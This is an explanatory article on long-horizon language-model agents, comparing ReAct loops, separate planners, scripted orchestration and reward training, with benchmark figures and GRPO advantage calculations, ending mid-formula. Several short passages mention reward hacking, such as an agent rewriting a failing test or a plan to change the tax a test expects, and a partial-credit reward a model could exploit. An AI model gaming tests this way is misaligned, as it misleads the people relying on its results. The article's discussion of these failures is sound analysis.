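# Hierarchical planning and reward-trained decision policies in long-horizon language-model agents, and their reliability

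## Who decides an agent's next step

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model chooses an action, reads the result, and then chooses the next action. The actions are mostly tool calls, such as searching files, running a program or querying a database. The harness is the software around the model that runs the tools, assembles the text the model reads (its context), and handles retries and stopping. A task's horizon is the number of dependent decisions it requires. A question that one web search can answer has a horizon of one or two. Repairing a large program may take sixty decisions, and a mistake at the tenth can spoil the fifty that follow.

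Builders of agents have used three things to determine the next step on a task of that length: a written plan, a policy that the model learned by training on rewards, and plain program code. One system can use all three.

### One repair, four set-ups

Suppose a company's invoicing program adds sales tax twice whenever an order has a discount code. An agent must find the bug, fix it, test the fix and report. It can search the code, read and edit files, and run the test suite.

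The simplest arrangement is a loop, best known from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). At step t the model has a context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), the record of every observation and action so far, and a policy π(a_t | c_t), which maps this context to the next action. ReAct adds free text to the permitted actions. Such a passage, called a "thought", extends the context for the next choice but changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. In the invoice repair, the order of steps isn't fixed beforehand. The model might write that tax is probably computed in the billing module, search there, read two files, write that the discount routine taxes an amount that already includes tax, edit a line and run the tests. If a test fails, it writes a new thought about why.

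The 2022 experiments gave a frozen model, PaLM-540B, a few worked examples in its prompt. On household tasks in a text simulator (ALFWorld, described below), the best ReAct prompt reached 71% success, against 45% for the best prompt built from the same examples with the thoughts removed. On a simulated shopping site, the figures were 40.0% and 30.1%. The cause of the gain is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the ALFWorld results to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, and reports that even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected performance. That argument concerns few-shot prompting of older models, but the loop itself is still in use. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, with feedback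 from the environment.

A second design separates planning from execution. *A Survey on Agent Workflow* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that breaks the task down and assigns the parts, and an executor that carries out particular subtasks or tool calls. For the invoices, the planner might write four subgoals: reproduce the double tax in a failing test, locate the line responsible, change it so that all tests pass, and write the report. Each subgoal then guides perhaps fifteen consecutive actions by the executor, which may be the same model under another prompt. The two designs overlap, since a ReAct thought can also contain a plan. In the ReAct loop, however, the plan is one more passage in a growing context, and later thoughts can override it without anyone noticing. When the plan is separate, the harness can show it to the executor at every step or send it back for revision.

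Under deterministic orchestration, program code determines the order of steps, when to branch or retry, and when to stop. The model does difficult work within the steps but never chooses the next one. For example, a script gives the model a bug report and asks for a test that exposes the bug. It runs the test to confirm that it fails, asks the model for a patch, and runs the whole test suite. If the suite fails, the script returns the error output to the model, at most three times, and then passes the case to a person. If the suite passes, the script asks the model for a report.

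Anthropic calls such systems workflows and reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use at run time. It recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. The invoice repair doesn't fit neatly into either category, since its four stages are known in advance but the number of files to search is not. The categories also overlap. One of the workflow patterns Anthropic lists has a central model (an orchestrator) decide at run time which subtasks to hand to other models, and Anthropic notes that agents commonly run under a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of iterations. Identifying which decisions the code makes and which the model makes is usually more informative than choosing a label for the system.

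Reward training is a way to produce the model's policy, while the loop, the plan and the script determine what the harness does at run time. In training, the model attempts thousands of repairs. Developers run tests at the end of each attempt, score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and adjust the model's weights to make the choices behind better scores more likely. They can then put the trained model in a ReAct loop, use it as a planner or an executor (or train both roles together), or call it from a script. A comparison between planning and reward training is therefore of little use to a designer unless it holds one fixed while varying the other.

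### States, returns and advantages

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains on rewards, has a small vocabulary. The state s is the situation in which the agent must choose. The action a is what it does there, and the policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. After an action the environment may return a reward R, a number. The return from step t onwards is the sum of the rewards still to come,

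G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, note that γ is commonly 1 for language models and that the reward is typically zero until the end. With those settings every step of a successful invoice repair has a return of 1 and every step of a failed one has a return of 0.

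Their survey treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state, so the model's output determines the next state. For a tool-using agent, however, the decision that matters is usually a whole tool call, often many tokens long, and the result comes from outside the model. The agent also does not see the full state. For example, the fault may be in a file it has not opened. It has to rely on its context instead, which is sometimes a poor substitute for the state.

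The advantage of an action measures how much better it turns out than the average from the same state: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected return from s when the policy chooses the action. Say the agent has reproduced the double tax but not yet found its cause. It traces the function calls half the time, and 70% of those runs succeed. Otherwise it edits the first plausible line, which succeeds 10% of the time. The average success rate is 40%, so tracing has an advantage of +0.3 and editing has an advantage of −0.3. Training should therefore make the agent trace more often.

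In practice, the trainer isn't given those percentages. It gets a single number for a run of sixty actions, and working out which decisions raised or lowered that number is the problem of credit assignment. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all current methods for language models work from the return of the complete run. The crudest of these methods give pointless file reads in a successful repair the same credit as the edit that fixed the bug. Over enough runs, the credit for pointless steps should average out, because they occur in failed runs too, but each run of a long task is expensive.

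### Choosing more than one step at a time

Reinforcement learning researchers had a formal account of high-level decisions long before language models could act as agents. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option is available, π is the low-level policy that picks actions while the option runs, and β(s) is the probability of stopping on reaching state s. In their example, an option for opening a door is available where there is a door, its policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and it stops once the door is open. A policy over options, μ, makes the high-level decisions by picking an option, letting it run until it stops, and picking again. A single action is an option that lasts one step, so the same framework covers both levels.

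"Reproduce the fault" is an option in this sense. It is available once there is a bug report and a program that runs. Its policy writes and runs small tests, and it stops when a test shows the double tax. The whole repair takes sixty actions, but only four decisions at the level of μ.

In the options framework, an agent's action depends on both the state and the option it is following. With the billing module open, an agent that is locating the fault should read, and an agent that is repairing it should edit. An executor that acts the same way under every subgoal is not following the plan in any useful sense. A stopping rule based only on the current state cannot count attempts, so "give up after fifteen tries" needs a rule that also uses what has happened since the option began. Sutton and colleagues call an option with such a rule semi-Markov. They also show that an agent can do better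 than its original plan by interrupting an option when another choice starts to look better.

Written subgoals for language models often don't state when the subgoal is finished. Yao and colleagues saw the effects of this when they restricted the model's thoughts to remarks on the state of the environment and what remained to be done. Success on ALFWorld fell from 71% to 53%, and the model often misjudged whether a subgoal was finished or which one came next. The options framework allows a planner, a policy learned from rewards, or a line of code to make the high-level choice.

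### Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes long horizon, long context and long-term memory. A task has a long horizon if it needs many decisions. A model has a long context if it can attend to many tokens at once. A system has long-term memory if information from one step or session remains available later. The invoice repair may need sixty decisions yet fit in a short context if the harness summarises old test output, though the summary may omit an important detail. Answering a single question about a million tokens of source code requires a long context but very few decisions. A chatbot that stores a user's preferred date format has long-term memory even if all its tasks are short.

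METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the confusingly similar term "time horizon" for the length of task that a model completes at a fixed success rate, such as 50%. Task length here means the time a skilled human would need, not the number of decisions the agent makes. This time horizon has grown roughly exponentially across recent models.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

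An average success rate does not reveal whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones. Two statistics do. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard estimator for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates for that task are

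pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Evaluators then average over tasks. At k = 1 both equal the ordinary success rate.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of their runs on ten tasks. One always solves the same eight tasks and never the other two, so its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 80%. The other has an independent 80% chance of solving each task in every run, so its pass@3 is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, and its pass^3 is 0.8³, or 51.2%. The first agent is easier to use because it is more predictable, and its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

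Current models fall between these extremes. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-step tool use in product settings and gives no partial credit, the top model, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.79% over three runs. It solved 87.62% of tasks at least once (pass@3) and 58.82% in all three runs (pass^3). If every task had been equally hard for it, the same average would imply about 98% and 40%, respectively. So Kimi-K3 dependably solves some tasks and fails others, but it solved about 29% of tasks in only one or two of the three runs.

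The choice of statistic depends on whether there is a way to tell a good run from a bad one. In the 2021 coding experiments, a version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% of problems with one sample. When the experimenters drew 100 samples per problem, it solved 77.5% if they used the unit tests to choose a sample, but 44.5% if they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. Most of the benefit of repeated attempts came from the unit tests. A company with good tests for its invoices can run the repair agent five times and keep a patch that passes. An agent that issues refunds to customers has no such check, so pass^k is the better guide to how it will behave.

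### Five benchmarks

The evidence on planning, training and orchestration draws repeatedly on a handful of test environments:

- ALFWorld, from Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, sets six types of household task in a text simulation, such as heating an object and putting it in its place, with 134 test games in rooms absent from training.
- WebShop, which *WebShop* (2022) introduced, is a simulated shopping site where the agent must buy a product that matches a written instruction.
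- WebArena gives the agent working websites, among them a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and checks whether it achieved the outcome that the user asked for.
- TravelPlanner asks for a trip itinerary of several days that respects a budget and other constraints, using tools that look up flights, accommodation and restaurants.
- SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 human-screened issues from real software projects on GitHub, and the project's tests judge the agent's patch.

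SWE-bench Verified is the closest of the five to the invoice repair, but its scores should be interpreted with some care. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists the parent benchmark, SWE-bench, among those that report single-run success under idealised conditions and so do not measure consistency. Chen and colleagues' survey of long-horizon agents cites findings that a substantial share of reported SWE-bench solutions reflect weak tests or leaked training data.

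### Three positions

Advocates of explicit planning argue that choosing subgoals and choosing the next action are different jobs, and that an agent does both better when it does them separately. Advocates of reward training reply that a model trained on the outcomes of many long runs learns when to search, test or give up, and needs less structure from its designers. Advocates of deterministic orchestration would have fixed code make every decision whose right answer the designers already know. For example, code should run the test suite after each patch, because a model that has to choose whether to run it will sometimes skip it.

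Taking decisions away from the model makes an agent less flexible. That loss is easier to justify if a small chance of error at each step multiplies over sixty steps than if agents notice and undo most of their mistakes. A plan helps only if the agent follows it, and the agent must also recognise when the plan is wrong. Reward training depends on how well the reward matches the intended result. Code can pass its tests and still charge the wrong tax, for example. When the reward and the goal differ in this way (reward misspecification), a model may learn to exploit the difference, for instance by rewriting the failing test (reward hacking). The remaining disputes are over whether an orchestrator that delegates to subagents, each working in its own context, outperforms a single agent, and whether letting the model choose the order of steps works better than a fixed sequence on the same tasks.

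## The case for separating planning from execution

The first argument for a separate planner is that it makes few decisions. In the invoice repair it makes only four, so there are only four to check if the strategy turns out to be wrong. *SCOPE* (Lu, Seshadri and Suleman, 2025) describes this as shortening the decision horizon, and cites earlier work on hierarchical reinforcement learning in which a shorter horizon made credit assignment easier and exploration more structured. The executor still has to take all sixty actions, but the subgoals divide them into short tasks.

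Separating planning from execution also keeps contexts short. Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Plan-and-Act* that a single model that sets the strategy and chooses every click often loses track of the objective. Their web agent discards old page source after each action, so the executor works from a short context, and the plan keeps the facts that later steps need.

The third benefit is that people and programs can read a plan before the agent acts on it. If the plan for the invoices includes "change the tax that the failing test expects", a reviewer can delete that line. In a ReAct loop, the same intention might appear only one line before the edit. This benefit depends on subgoals being easy to understand, and a planner doesn't always produce such subgoals. Lu and colleagues get theirs from a Python program, written by a language model, that splits human demonstrations into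 segments, and they concede that these subgoals are hard to interpret.

### The loop, step by step

The planner first breaks the request into steps. For an instruction to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, Erdogan and colleagues' planner writes two steps: open the contributors page, then identify the top contributor and follow that account.

The next step is a feasibility check, which many systems leave out. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, weights each step a language model proposes by a learned estimate of whether the robot can carry it out. Lu and colleagues check feasibility while training their planner by simulating the executor on each proposed subgoal. If the executor doesn't reach the subgoal within a set number of steps, the simulation returns the planner to where it started. A sensible subgoal can still fail this test because the executor isn't good enough. Chen and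 colleagues think the main risk of planning first is committing early to a plan the agent cannot carry out.

The executor then works on one subgoal until it finishes or runs out of steps. *SCOPE* checks for completion with a short function that returns 1 if the current state satisfies the subgoal and 0 otherwise. This is easy in its test environment, a text version of Minecraft called TextCraft, where the state is a list of items the agent holds. In the invoice repair, "all tests pass" would be just as easy to check, but "locate the line responsible" would be harder because the executor can name the wrong line.

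After the executor returns control, the planner observes the result and revises the remaining steps. Once the contributors page is open, for example, the revised plan can name the account to follow. The planner and actor may also interpret the same screen differently. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), the harness lists the conflicts between their readings, tells both that neither reading is assumed correct, and has them look again before the proposed action runs.

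The loop stops when a check on the final goal succeeds or the budget runs out. On TextCraft, Lu and colleagues' small trained planner and executor succeeded in 56% of tasks and took 3.0 seconds per task. ADaPT, an earlier hierarchical agent that used GPT-3.5, succeeded in 52% and took 164.4 seconds. Since both systems are hierarchical, the result is stronger evidence that calling a large model is slow than that having a planner helps.

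### How much to plan before acting

Planners differ in how far ahead they commit. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, write the two extremes as follows, with q for the user's request, a for an action and o for the result:

- complete plan first: (a_1, …, a_T) ~ π(q)
- one step at a time: a_t ~ π(q, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

If a complete plan fails at step k, the planner can write a new one from π(q, a_1, o_1, …, a_k, o_k), with the same information a step-by-step agent would have at that point. The step-by-step agent can use new information after every action, whereas the planner can use it only when something triggers a revision.

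Recursive decomposition does not fix the depth of the plan in advance. In *ReAcTree* (2025), an agent working on a goal can reason, act or expand. To expand, it writes subgoals and a control-flow node that determines how to run them. Each subgoal goes to a new agent with its own prompt and context, which can expand in turn, and success or failure passes back up the tree. ADaPT decomposes a task only after the executor has failed at it.

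*ReCAP* (2025) keeps everything in one shared context instead. The model writes an ordered list of subtasks and attempts the first. If that subtask is a single action, the environment executes it; otherwise, the procedure calls itself on the subtask. When the call returns, the harness puts the parent's reasoning and remaining subtasks back into the context, and the model revises the list. Without that step, the parent plan could be thousands of tokens back when the agent next needs it.

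The last approach searches over several plans. Tree of Thoughts, from 2023, has the model write alternative partial solutions, evaluate them, and backtrack from poor ones. This works well for reasoning, where abandoning a branch wastes only computation. An agent that acts in the world often can't evaluate a branch without trying it, and it can't undo some actions, such as paying a refund. Search also requires the most computation of these approaches, and it accounts for only 9 of the 182 planning papers in Chen and colleagues' survey.

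Chen and colleagues argue that the right amount of advance planning depends on how predictable the environment is. They add that nobody has yet tested this cleanly. The best controlled comparison covers only predictable environments.

### Complete plans against single steps

Otani and colleagues compared two kinds of agent, giving both the same questions, tools and examples, and nearly identical prompts. One wrote a complete sequence of tool calls and wrote a new sequence only if a call failed. The other chose one call at a time. The roughly 3,000 questions required combining facts from structured databases or from Wikipedia. They ran each configuration three times with four models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash.

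In 16 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, the two agents' accuracy differed by no more than 3.2 percentage points. On one database set, GPT-4.1-mini scored 80.4% with complete plans and 80.6% step by step. The step-by-step agent used 119,431 input tokens per question, compared with 43,719 for the agent that planned first, because it processes the tool definitions and the history again at every call. Otani and colleagues summarise the reduction in input tokens as a factor of two to three, though across the 20 pairings it ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 and was largest where the tool definitions were long. They also report that planning first reduced output tokens for both reasoning models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, but their figures show this only for GPT-5-mini. The three non-reasoning models produced more output tokens when they planned first.

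In one of the four exceptions, Qwen3 did better step by step on the Wikipedia questions, with 61.5% against 51.7%. In the other three, Gemini-3-Flash did better with complete plans on database sets, by 17 points on one of them. On the Wikipedia questions, Gemini-3-Flash repeated a failed call with exactly the same arguments at least once in 45.5% of cases when choosing single steps and in 5.9% when writing complete plans. Otani and colleagues conjecture that having to write out the whole remaining plan pushes a model to reconsider its approach, while a request for one more step makes it more likely to try the same thing again.

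Both agents were less accurate on questions with greater depth and breadth, and in most settings a regression found no significant difference in how much their accuracy fell. The experimenters drew each question as a graph of tool calls. Its depth d is the longest chain of calls that depend on one another, and its breadth b is the total number of calls divided by d. For example, asking whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees takes four calls: look up Google, look up Instagram, find its parent, and compare. The longest chain has three calls, so d = 3 and b = 4/3. The regression doesn't prove that difficulty affected both agents equally, but a large general advantage for step-by-step planning on harder questions would probably have shown up in a sample of this size.

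The result covers low-level tool calls on well-defined data tasks, and Otani and colleagues acknowledge that planning one step at a time may be better for exploratory work. Their tasks suited complete plans because the question largely determined which calls were necessary, and because a tool that found nothing valid reported a failure, which prompted the agent to replan. In the invoice repair, a search of the wrong module would return plausible code and no error, so an agent that replans only on failure would continue with its original plan.

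Results from web navigation fit this reading. When Erdogan and colleagues let their planner revise the plan after every action, the success rate rose from 43.63% to 53.94%. However, they compared constant revision only with no revision, and they gave the revising planner extra training, so the experiment can't show whether revision on demand would have been enough. They list replanning after every action as a drawback of their method and suggest that the executor could decide when to ask for a new plan.

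### Training a planner

Language models' training data contains few examples of plans for particular websites or simulators, and a bad plan can be worse than none. Three projects trained planners separately and compared them with planners that lacked this training and with no planner. The table gives some of their results as percentages. Within each row, the executors share a base model, but in the first row their fine-tuning differs. Erdogan and colleagues trained the no-planner executor in the ReAct style, without plans, so its 36.4 comes from a different executor than the other two figures. ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, gives partial credit.

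| Executor and test | No planner | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, WebArena-Lite (Erdogan and colleagues) | 36.4 | 17.2 | 42.4 |
| GPT-4.1, ALFWorld, new rooms (Si and colleagues) | 72.4 | 78.5 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld, new rooms (Tan and colleagues) | 75.4 | 54.5 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld, new variations (Tan and colleagues) | 29.8 | 38.4 | 44.1 |

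Plan-and-Act, the system behind the first row, builds its training plans from successful runs. A web agent attempts tasks, and a second model discards the runs it judges to have failed. GPT-4o then reads each remaining run and writes the plan that would have produced it, noting which actions belong to which step. This keeps the plans tied to what the websites allow. A run of about eight actions gives eight training examples for the executor but only one for the planner, so Erdogan and colleagues had GPT-4o write 10,000 more requests with plans, using the real ones as models, and then another 5,000 aimed at the kinds of task on which the planner had failed.

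WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks taken from WebArena. The best executor without a planner solved 36.97% of them, and the best one with the trained planner solved 43.63%, a gain of about eleven tasks. Replanning after each action raised the success rate to 53.94%, and adding written reasoning before each plan and action raised it to 57.58%. An executor with no web training went from 9.85% to 44.24% when it received plans from the trained, replanning planner, which is the strongest evidence here that good plans can make up for a weak executor.

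The comparison doesn't isolate the separation of roles, though. The agent without a planner had a differently trained executor and never received the 15,000 extra plans, so some of the gain may come from what those plans contain about the websites. The lead was also smaller on the full WebArena benchmark, where the best version of Plan-and-Act scored 48.15% and an earlier agent built on GPT-4-Turbo scored 45.7%.

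EAGLET, from Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, judges a plan by how much it helps. The method uses two executors built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a novice that has had no task training and an expert that has already been through reward training. Each attempts the task with and without the plan. First, a stronger model writes plans from successful runs, and the trainers discard any plan that lowers either executor's score. They fine-tune the planner on the rest. In the second stage the planner writes its own plans and earns, for each executor,

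R = (1 + α)^(n − m) if the plan raised the executor's score, and 0 otherwise,

where n is the number of steps without the plan, m is the number with it, and α is 0.2. The trainers add the two rewards, plus a small one for correct formatting. If a plan turns a failure after twelve steps into a success after ten, it earns 1.2², or 1.44, from that executor.

The formula shows why one executor would not be enough. ALFWorld scores only success or failure, so even a good plan gets no reward if the executor would have succeeded without it. A planner trained only with an expert executor would therefore learn nothing from most easy tasks, while training only with a novice might lead it to write plans that hinder a better executor.

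The planner raised the average score across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop from 39.5 to 59.4 for the untrained Llama model, from 75.5 to 82.2 for GPT-4.1 and from 84.5 to 88.1 for GPT-5. Stronger executors gained less. With the planner, GPT-5 also needed fewer steps on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, averaging 9.4 instead of 11.4. Si and colleagues' reward compares the novice's performance with and without a plan. Replacing it with the novice's plain completion rate lowered GPT-4.1's ALFWorld score modestly, from 84.0 to 81.5.

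The same experiments also offer support for reward training. Training the Llama executor on rewards, with no planner, raised its score from 39.5 to 82.8, more than twice the gain from adding a planner alone. Adding the planner to that trained executor raised the score to 87.6. Si and colleagues report that their planner needs about 50 training iterations, while reward training of the executor needs about 400. But producing the expert that grades the plans takes those same 400 iterations, so only a team that already has such an expert saves training iterations.

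*From Coarse to Fine* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaPlan-H, which adjusts how detailed the plan is. Its planner writes one to three levels, each a complete plan for the task and more detailed than the one before. To find the right depth for a training task, the researchers have GPT-4o write five three-level plans, then make three versions of each, with one, two and three levels. An executor tries all fifteen versions, and the researchers keep the one with the highest average score, preferring fewer levels. They fine-tune the planner on the plans they keep, then train it on pairs of plans to prefer better depth and better content.

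Tan and colleagues tested planners with five executors. Plans from an untrained GPT-4o lowered the score in eight of ten comparisons on ALFWorld and raised it in nine of ten on ScienceWorld. A sensible, general plan may be enough for ScienceWorld's experiments, while ALFWorld's household simulator has rules that a planner can only learn from experience. The trained planner beat the no-plan baseline for every executor on both benchmarks.

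The evidence for adapting a plan's depth is weaker. With the Llama executor on ALFWorld's new rooms, adaptive plans scored 59.0% and plans fixed at three levels scored 50.8%. On ScienceWorld, the fixed plans did better, scoring 62.6 against 58.8 on familiar tasks and 56.0 against 55.3 on new ones. The number of levels may also matter less than their content. Tan and colleagues' one-level planner reached 25.7% on ALFWorld's familiar rooms, barely above the 25.0% without a plan, while an earlier trained planner that also writes a single level reached 50.0%.

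All three projects trained the planner separately from the executor, although the two can be trained together. None of these scores shows whether the executor followed the plan or merely did better because it had more text about the task in its context.

### Can a language model check its own plan?

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models cannot plan by themselves or reliably verify plans. They hold that claims to the contrary confuse knowing roughly how tasks of a certain kind go, which models are good at, with producing a sequence of actions that will actually execute. The difference shows when subgoals interfere with each other. "Remove the tax from the discount routine" and "keep refunds correct" are both sensible steps in a plan, but if refunds use the same routine, the first undoes the second.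 *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) repeats the further criticism that reported successes come from tasks where such interactions don't matter, or from people who keep prompting until they see a plan they like.

One answer is to have the model translate the request and other software do the planning. In LLM+P (2023), the language model turns a request into a formal specification, which planning researchers commonly write in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The specification lists the objects, the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. A classical planner, which is an ordinary search program, then finds a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Any plan it returns is valid for the specification, but if the model left out the fact that refunds share the discount routine, the planner will solve the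 wrong problem. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models and found that only some could write the actions for such a specification, so the translation can't be assumed to work.

Kambhampati and colleagues prefer to let the language model propose plans. In their LLM-Modulo framework, external checkers test each plan against a formal model of the task, and the language model tries again if they find a fault. A plan that passes is as trustworthy as the checkers, even if the language model that wrote it is unreliable.

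More recent results refute half of the objection, the claim that language models cannot produce valid plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports tests on 360 new tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best classical planner solved 234. GPT-5 was about level with the classical planners, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Replacing all meaningful names in the tasks with arbitrary ones lowered the models' scores, so they get some help from what the names mean, but Gemini remained competitive.

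These tests don't refute the claim about checking, because a separate validation program, not the model, judged every plan. Gemini failed on 115 tasks, and without the validator a user would have had to rely on the model to identify them. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information.

The builders of trained planners have largely accepted that plans need external checks. EAGLET and AdaPlan-H keep a plan only if an executor does well with it in a simulator, and Plan-and-Act filters runs with a separately trained judge. But those checks happen during training. When the finished planner writes a plan for a live website, there is usually no formal model to test it against, and the first reliable check is often the result of an action the agent has already taken.

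## The case for training the agent on rewards

If the result of an action is often the first reliable check on a plan, designers can also use those results for training. The main argument for this is that nobody can write down every useful decision in advance. In the invoice repair, the agent has to judge whether the bug is simple enough to fix without a plan, how many files to read before editing one, and whether a failing test means the patch or the test is wrong. It may also have to decide when to give up. Experienced programmers make these judgements well but would struggle to list their rules. A fixed instruction such as "plan before you edit" wastes time on easy bugs. With reward training, the designer specifies only how to score the result, and the model can learn from its own attempts when to plan, retry or stop.

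*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that training an agent on rewards can work. With a ReAct prompt, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B completed 31.2% of ALFWorld tasks and 19.5% of WebShop purchases. After training on the outcomes of its own attempts, it completed 75.5% to 90.8% of the ALFWorld tasks and 65.7% to 75.2% of the purchases, depending on the training algorithm. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that was only prompted, completed 60.3% and 35.9%. The before-and-after comparison is more informative than the one with Gemini, because the trained models had practised on the same kinds of task. Some models without training on these tasks also do better on ALFWorld than Gemini did here, as GPT-4.1 did in Si and colleagues' tests.

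### One training cycle

In each training cycle, the trainer runs the model several times on each task in a batch, starting every run of a task from the same initial state. The model acts until it finishes or reaches a limit, and a program scores each run. The trainer converts the scores into advantages, then updates the model to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The next cycle uses the updated model. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of small agents in games and on WebShop, used eight starting states per cycle with sixteen runs from each. Its agents learned faster from fresh runs than from a batch reused for five or ten updates.

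A run also contains text the model did not write, such as search results and test output. The trainer has to leave these tokens out of the update. Otherwise, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns, the model learns to imitate its tools' output.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, estimates advantages with the help of a critic, a second model that predicts the return from each point in a run. PPO also limits how far one batch can change the policy. For each token, it maximises

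min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A),

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the run. The clip function keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. If ε is 0.2, making a good token more than 20% likelier brings no further gain, and neither does making a bad token more than 20% less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024, saves memory by dropping the critic and comparing runs at the same task with each other. If G runs earn rewards R_1, …, R_G, every token that the model wrote in run i gets the advantage

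A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G),

and the update uses the same clipped objective. Yang and colleagues find that methods without a critic dominate current practice, although some researchers argue that a critic helps on long tasks.

Suppose an agent attempts the invoice repair eight times, with a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and two attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each successful run gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each failed run gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. *TAPO* (2026) points out that this method assigns a run's advantage to every step in it. An edit to the wrong file therefore gets +1.73 if the agent later undoes it and the run succeeds, while a careful trace of the function calls gets −0.58 if the run fails.

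Dividing by the standard deviation makes a success count for more when it is rare. If only one of the eight runs had succeeded, it would get +2.65, whereas if four had succeeded, each success would get +1. Feng and colleagues warn that very hard and very easy tasks can therefore have too much influence on the update, and they tested a version without the division.

### When every attempt fails

If all eight runs in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts will fail all eight with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%. A model that succeeds in 99% of its attempts has the same problem, because about 92% of its groups contain no failure.

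Agents succeed less often on longer tasks. *h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which a run earns a reward only if every step is correct, and proves that the number of runs needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the number of steps. In this model, training on short tasks before longer ones avoids this exponential growth.

Another remedy is to begin with imitation. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on TravelPlanner. Qwen2.5-7B initially succeeded on 0.1% of the test tasks, so more than 99% of its groups of eight attempts would have contained no success. Fine-tuning on 1,198 successful runs from a stronger model raised its success rate to 19.7%. At that rate, if every task were equally hard, only about 17% of groups would contain no success. Reward training then raised the success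 rate to as high as 62.8%, though this result depends partly on the demonstrations.

The mix of training tasks also matters. Wu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model reached 25.9% after training on 1,000 hard requests, 45.3% after 1,000 easy ones, and 49.9% after a mixture of the two. They attribute the poor result from training on hard requests to the rarity of successful runs.

Partial credit can also help larger models. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter model. In four attempts per task, the model fully succeeded at least once on 16.8% of tasks but earned some reward on 82.7%. The reward was based on the fraction of criteria that a run satisfied. Low-scoring runs received a minimum reward for effort, which a model could learn to exploit.

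### Credit for individual steps

Whole-run credit is much less accurate for failed runs than for successful ones. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. Across four benchmarks, 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect, while 25.5% to 64.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct. GRPO would discourage all of those correct steps. A method that gives more accurate credit could therefore need fewer runs.

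One way to get that accuracy is to return to each state, try several actions, and continue each to the end, but the cost is prohibitive. Feng and colleagues' method, GiGPO, instead looks for states that recurred by chance. Runs that start from the same point often pass through the same page or room, and a single run may return to it. For each recurring state, GiGPO collects the actions taken there and compares the discounted return R_t that followed each one:

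A^S(a_t) = (R_t − mean return from that state) / F,

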